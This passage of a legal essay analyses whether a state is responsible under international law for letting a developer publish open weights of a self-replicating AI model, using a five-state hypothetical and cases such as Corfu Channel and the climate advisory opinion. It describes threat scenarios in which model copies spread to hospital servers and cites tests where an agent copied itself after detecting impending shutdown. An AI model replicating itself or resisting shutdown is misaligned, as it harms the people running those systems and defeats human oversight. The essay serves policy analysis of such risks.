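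A state that allows the tenth release knows more than one that allowed the first, because nine earlier models have shown what such systems can do and some may have caused incidents. The state therefore has less excuse for not testing the tenth model, even though a test is less likely to justify a ban.

The tenth model may also be better than the ninth. In the British and American assessment, Kimi K3 got further through the simulated network than GLM-5.2 had a few weeks earlier. If M spreads noticeably better than anything already public, State A should treat its release as the first release of that higher ability. State A should compare M with the strongest public replicator under the same conditions and with the same harness, and count how many machines each model could run on.

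So a careful state would hold back a first release until it had brought the risk under control. If a tenth release added little risk, the state could allow it after a test, provided that it shared the results, warned other governments and helped likely victims improve their defences. State A's inaction falls short in both cases, though a court would probably judge it more severely over the first release.

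### Benefits and the balance of interests

State A can also argue that the comparison so far leaves out the benefits to State E and everyone else. Kapoor and colleagues list benefits that are hard to get from a closed model. People can adapt an open model to a neglected language, run it without sending sensitive data to a company, and repeat an experiment on the same version years later. More people also get to decide how the model should behave. Kapoor and colleagues note, however, that some research needs the training data as well as the weights.

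The 2001 articles allow states to consider such benefits. Article 10 lists factors that the two states should weigh when they consult each other about a risky activity. One is the importance of the activity, including its social, economic and technical advantages for the state of origin, in relation to the potential harm to the other state. The list is not exhaustive, so State A could also point to benefits abroad, such as a hospital in State E that runs M on its own computers to keep patients' records private.

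Other factors on the list help State E. The states must consider whether anyone can prevent or repair the harm, and nobody can recall published weights. They must also consider whether the activity could take place by other means. The developer could offer M through its own servers or publish it after a test, and in the equal-model variant users could get most of the benefits from the model already public. Another factor is how much each state will contribute to the cost of prevention. If State A offered to pay for detection tools in State E, its decision to allow the release would look much more reasonable.

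Article 10 also refers to the standards that the affected state applies to comparable activities. If State E lets its own developers publish models that replicate themselves as well as M does, it would struggle to argue that State A should have banned M. This could weaken many governments' complaints, since few have any rules on open weights.

The balance helps states choose between preventive measures but does not excuse a state that takes none. Even when consultations fail and the state of origin goes ahead, article 9 requires it to take the other state's interests into account. In the standard case State A consulted nobody, and there is no sign that it weighed the danger abroad against the benefits at home. A court could give it real credit for a written assessment made before the release, even one that reached a debatable conclusion. The court would have much less reason to credit benefits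 that State A's lawyers listed after the outbreak.

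## Harm that passes through many hands after release

State A can also argue in its defence that other people did the damage. Suppose the developer publishes M in State A as before. A programmer in State B downloads the weights, removes the safeguards and trains the model to break into computers more reliably. A criminal in State C launches this version. Its copies take over servers in State D and spread from there to hospitals in State E.

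State A will say that people outside its control chose to alter M and to launch it. It may add that the copies in State E could descend from several published models, so the harm has no single source. States B, C and D may have broken duties of their own, since each has to take reasonable care over activities in its territory. But State E is claiming only against State A, and it has to link State A's permission to the damage in its own territory.

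### Whether a later deliberate act ends the duty

In many national legal systems, a later person's free and deliberate act can break the chain of causation. If a shop sells a kitchen knife and the customer stabs a neighbour, the customer is responsible and the shop normally is not. State A would like a court to treat the publication of M in the same way.

This reasoning fails when someone had a duty to guard against the later act. A night watchman who leaves a warehouse unlocked can't defend himself by blaming the thief. The duty to prevent genocide works the same way, because it concerns other people's deliberate crimes. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the evidence indicated that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff decided on the Srebrenica killings without instructions from Yugoslavia, which did not have "effective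 control" over the operations. This did not excuse Yugoslavia for failing to try to prevent the killings.

State A can answer that Yugoslavia knew whom it had to restrain and was paying some of their officers, whereas State A had never heard of the programmer or the criminal. That difference is real, but State A had power over the developer, and the *Alabama* arbitration suggests that power over a supplier can be enough. The arbitrators applied rules that Britain and the United States had agreed on beforehand and held Britain liable for letting the ship leave, although a Confederate crew used it to sink ships far from Britain.

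State E still has to show that State A should have expected the later acts, but not that State A could have named the people responsible, just as Britain didn't have to name the minelayers in the Corfu Channel. Removing safeguards is common, and hackers were already using open models against organisations in many countries by 2026, so State A should have expected both. Retraining is harder to judge. If M could already replicate in a third of attempts and the programmer raised that to half, he made an existing danger worse, but if M could not replicate at all and he spent a year and a large budget teaching it to, he created most of the danger himself.

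A court could ask what a competent tester would have found before the release, including after the kind of retraining that Tse and colleagues advise developers to allow for. If testing would have revealed the ability, State A should have foreseen the altered version too. If the programmer needed a technique that nobody had invented at the time of release, State A has a good defence.

### A model that nobody told to spread

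The chain looks different if no criminal is involved. Suppose an office worker in State C runs M as an assistant, and it copies itself to another machine after finding signs that someone will shut it down, as one agent did in Pan and colleagues' tests. State A then cannot point to anyone who decided to cause harm between the release and the damage. The case is closer to *Trail Smelter*, where fumes drifted across a border without further human action.

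However, State A could more plausibly say that it had not expected a model to replicate spontaneously, because UK AISI had reported no spontaneous attempts at replication in models released up to October 2025. Any government should expect criminals to use a powerful tool, but in that case a person's choice comes between the release and the harm.

Many outbreaks would probably combine human direction with spread that nobody directed. A criminal might tell M to steal from one bank, after which its copies move on to machines he never mentioned, including a hospital's. His decision explains why the outbreak began, but it spread beyond the bank because M could continue without him, an ability State A should have examined. A published hacking guide has no such ability, because a person has to carry out every attack in it.

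State E might never learn which of these things happened, since any surviving records of the first machine are in State C. It probably doesn't need to know this to prove that State A was careless, as long as State A should have foreseen a serious danger from M by either route.

### Arms transfers and complicity

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 already requires its parties to assess how others might use the weapons they export. A state may not authorise an export of conventional arms if it knows at the time that they would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Otherwise, it must assess the risk that they could be used to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, or offences under treaties on terrorism and organised crime. It must also consider measures that would reduce the risk, and refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains.

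A state that exports weapons is responsible for its own decision to let them go, but not for a later war crime as though its own soldiers had committed it. State E also complains about this kind of decision. In 2024 the International Court of Justice refused Nicaragua's request for an order stopping German arms supplies to Israel. But it reminded all states of their obligations when they transfer arms to parties to a conflict, to avoid the risk that recipients will use them to violate the Genocide Convention or the Geneva Conventions. A supplier must still consider what later users may do with the weapons, even though those users choose freely.

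State A can point to several differences. The treaty covers listed types of weapon and binds only its parties. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Weapons are made to do damage, while most people who download M will do nothing harmful with it. An arms exporter knows who the buyer is and can study its record, but nobody can assess everyone who might download a file.

Not knowing who will obtain M helps State A's case less than it seems to. A government that let a manufacturer leave missiles in a public square could not defend itself by saying that it didn't know who would take them. If State A can't screen the recipients, it has to judge the release by what the more dangerous ones are likely to do. But the benefits to everyone else still count, so this is a reason to test M carefully, not necessarily to ban it.

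Complicity is much harder to prove. A state is complicit if it knowingly helps with a wrong. Under article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the help must also go to another state, and the criminal in State C is a private person. In 2007 the International Court of Justice interpreted the Genocide Convention's separate rule on complicity as requiring a state to give aid with full knowledge of the facts. State A gave the criminal no aid beyond permitting a publication, and it knew nothing of his plan.

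One piece of evidence in the 2007 judgment shows how much less knowledge the duty of prevention requires than complicity does. The American general Wesley Clark had testified that he asked President Milošević how he could have allowed General Mladić to kill so many people at Srebrenica. Clark said Milošević replied that he had warned Mladić not to do it, but Mladić hadn't listened. Milošević denied saying this. The Court still cited the reported warning as a sign that the dangers were known, but the warning did not prove that Belgrade knew of the decision to kill all the men, as complicity would have required.

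For State A, the equivalent would be a briefing that M can break into weak servers and copy itself, and that criminals are looking for such a tool. The briefing would put State A on notice of a serious danger even if it did not identify any attack. If State A waited for an attacker's name before acting, it would be confusing the two rules.

### Being in breach and owing compensation

A court looks at State A's conduct to decide whether it broke its duty, and at what that conduct caused to decide whether it owes compensation. In 2007 Bosnia won a finding of breach but no compensation, because it could not show the required "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between Yugoslavia's failure and the killings. By thirteen votes to two, the judges held that a declaration of the breach was enough.

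The legal scholar Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, reads the 2025 climate opinion as departing from the rule that a state breaches the duty only when harm occurs. In the five-state chain the harm has already happened, so State A cannot use that rule to deny a breach.

State E is in some ways better placed than Bosnia was to claim compensation. Yugoslavia would have had to persuade an allied general not to commit a massacre during a war, whereas State A only had to order a company subject to its laws not to publish the model's weights, and the company would very probably have obeyed. Without the release, the programmer in State B would have had no weights to alter, unless he could have used another developer's model.

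Whether State E can get compensation depends on what State A should have done. If due care required State A to block M's release, blocking it would have kept M out of the criminal's hands. If due care required only a month's delay for testing, State E has to show that the test would have led State A to stop the release or the developer to change the model. If M had passed, the developer would have published the same weights a month later, and the outbreak would probably have followed. So the less due care required of State A, the harder it is for State E to get compensation for State A's failure to take it.

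The Corfu Channel case shows that a later or unknown wrongdoer does not rule out compensation. In December 1949 the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay about £844,000 for the ships and the dead and injured sailors, although somebody else had laid the mines. The International Law Commission cites this award as an example of a state owing full reparation when its failure was only one cause of the damage. However, the causal link was unusually clear because a warning would have kept the ships out of the minefield. A court could be less certain that any one measure would have protected the hospitals in State E.

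Under the Commission's articles, a court also considers whether the injured state's own negligence contributed to its injury. If State E's hospitals had ignored a known weakness in their servers for a year, State A might have to pay less.

### Several responsible states

In the climate proceedings that led to the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), some governments argued that responsibility was difficult, if not impossible, to assign because many states had caused the damage and many had suffered it. The Court held that each injured state may separately invoke the responsibility of every state whose wrongful act contributed to the damage. On that reasoning, State E can bring a claim against State A alone.

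State A could argue that its part was small, but Brunnée thinks a state can no longer excuse itself that way. Avila, Campos and colleagues, climate lawyers who published a guide for litigants in February 2026, quote the Court's statement that the "diffuse and multifaceted nature" of the conduct does not rule out the duty. Unlike emitters, the people in this chain contributed different things: a model, a modification and an attack. This difference hardly helps State A, because its contribution made the other two possible.

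State A might raise the procedural objection that judging it means judging State C. The International Court of Justice will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of a state that has not accepted its jurisdiction. But in 1992 the Court rejected a similar argument and allowed Nauru to sue Australia alone over phosphate mining, although Britain and New Zealand had shared responsibility with Australia for administering the island. Here too, the Court could decide whether State A examined M carefully without deciding whether State C's police were competent.

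How much State A would have to pay is less certain. In a 2022 judgment on Uganda's invasion of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Court said that when several actors cause damage, a single state may sometimes have to repair all of it, but that in other situations a court should divide the responsibility among them. State E would ask for full compensation, and State A would reply that the criminal in State C bears most of the blame. The Court has not given a formula for choosing between the two approaches.

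### Why copies are harder to trace than emissions

In the climate opinion, the Court kept the ordinary test for causation, a sufficiently direct and certain link, and called it flexible enough for the problem. It rejected some governments' argument that nobody could ever trace climate damage to a particular state, and others' request that judges presume the link. The Court said a claimant must first show that climate change caused a given event or trend, and then how far a particular state is responsible for the resulting damage.

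Governments report their emissions, and the Court considered it scientifically possible to work out each state's total contribution, past and present. If a state has produced 4% of the world's emissions, a court can at least start from that figure. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has already done much of the scientific work needed for the first step.

After an outbreak, investigators may be able to see fairly easily from the logs that an AI agent broke in and installed a copy of a model. Linking that copy to M is difficult because nobody keeps an inventory of copies. If investigators recover an intact copy, they have a good chance of making the link, because light retraining changes the weights only slightly. The link is much harder to find if the programmer in State B blended M with another model, or used M's answers to train a new one that contains none of M's weights. A hospital's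 staff will also want to wipe and restore their servers as soon as possible, which destroys the evidence.

Suppose investigators examine 1,000 infected servers in State E. They find copies of M on 500 and copies of another open model, published from a different state, on 200. The owners have already wiped the other 300. State A might be connected with between 50% and 80% of the infections, depending on how many of the wiped servers held M. Counting servers also does not measure damage, because one server may have run the ventilators and another the canteen's menus.

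According to the United Nations text, the Court accepts that when the exact extent of the damage cannot be established, a court may in exceptional cases award a global sum within the range that the evidence supports. This would help State E value the damage from the 500 servers. It would help less with the 300, where the doubt is about who caused the damage, because the Court also held that causation cannot be presumed.

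If copies of both models reached the same hospital and either alone would have shut it down, State A and the other state could each argue that the hospital would have failed even without its own model. Both would escape liability if a court asked only whether due care by that state would have averted the harm. State E's best answer is the Court's statement that concurrent causes are "not sufficient to exempt" a state from reparation, though the Court has not applied it to facts like these.

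State E might ask the Court to reverse the burden of proof, as the Court did for part of the claim against Uganda in 2022. Uganda's army had occupied and controlled the Congolese district of Ituri, so Uganda had to show that particular injuries there were not caused by its failure to meet its obligations as the occupying power. But State A has no such control in States D and E. The inferences the Court allowed in *Corfu Channel* don't fit well either, because most of the evidence about M's spread would be in States C, D and E, outside State A's control.

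### Responsibility where control lies

The founder of Drupal, the free website software, argues in an essay on dri.es that responsibility should follow control. A person who uses Drupal to run a fraudulent website is responsible for the fraud, while the Drupal project is responsible for things such as how it handles a reported security flaw. If this principle is applied to the five states, each government has a different task.

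| State | What happens there | What its government could do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The developer publishes M | Require a test, a delay or other conditions before release |
| B | A programmer alters M on his own computer | Very little unless somebody reports him |
| C | A criminal launches the altered version | Find and arrest him, probably after the launch |
| D | Copies run on other people's servers | Require basic security and help owners remove the copies |
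| E | Copies disable hospitals | Protect the hospitals and keep backups |

The essay does not support an argument by State A that, under this principle, only the last person with real control should be responsible. According to the essay, several people may be responsible for the same incident because each had a different chance to prevent it. One of its examples is that in many American states, a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone, even though the customer chose to drive. In the same way, States B, C and D may have been careless under the principle, but so may State A.

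The principle also relies on the assumption that people later in the chain can still prevent harm. The author's main example is a company that builds a model into a product and can limit the model's permissions, require a person's approval and record what happens. No such company controls a copy on a stolen server in State D. The programmer in State B and the criminal in State C had control, but they used it to cause the harm. The more easily M spreads by itself, the more of the remaining opportunities to prevent harm lie with State A. The author accepts that release could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control over a model that makes catastrophe much easier.

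He would still rarely let a government block a release. He asks for clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than move the release to another country. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, though he thought one eventually would. If a court accepted his test, State A could probably defend its decision not to ban M in the easy-test variant, where M had replicated only on deliberately weakened machines.

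But the test applies only to blocking a release. The author wants developers to be responsible for testing their models and deciding whether to publish them, and governments to impose obligations on whoever still has control. A government that let its developer publish M without any test did not meet even this fairly permissive standard. On this view, State A had a duty to act, though a smaller one than State E might claim.

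State E might prefer to claim directly from the people involved, but the programmer and the criminal may be impossible to find or unable to pay. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company is the clearer target for a claim, and the American developer's liability is unsettled. The paper considers treaties on nuclear accidents as a possible model. These generally make the plant's operator liable without proof of fault, so victims do not have to work out which of its suppliers was careless. No comparable treaty exists for AI.
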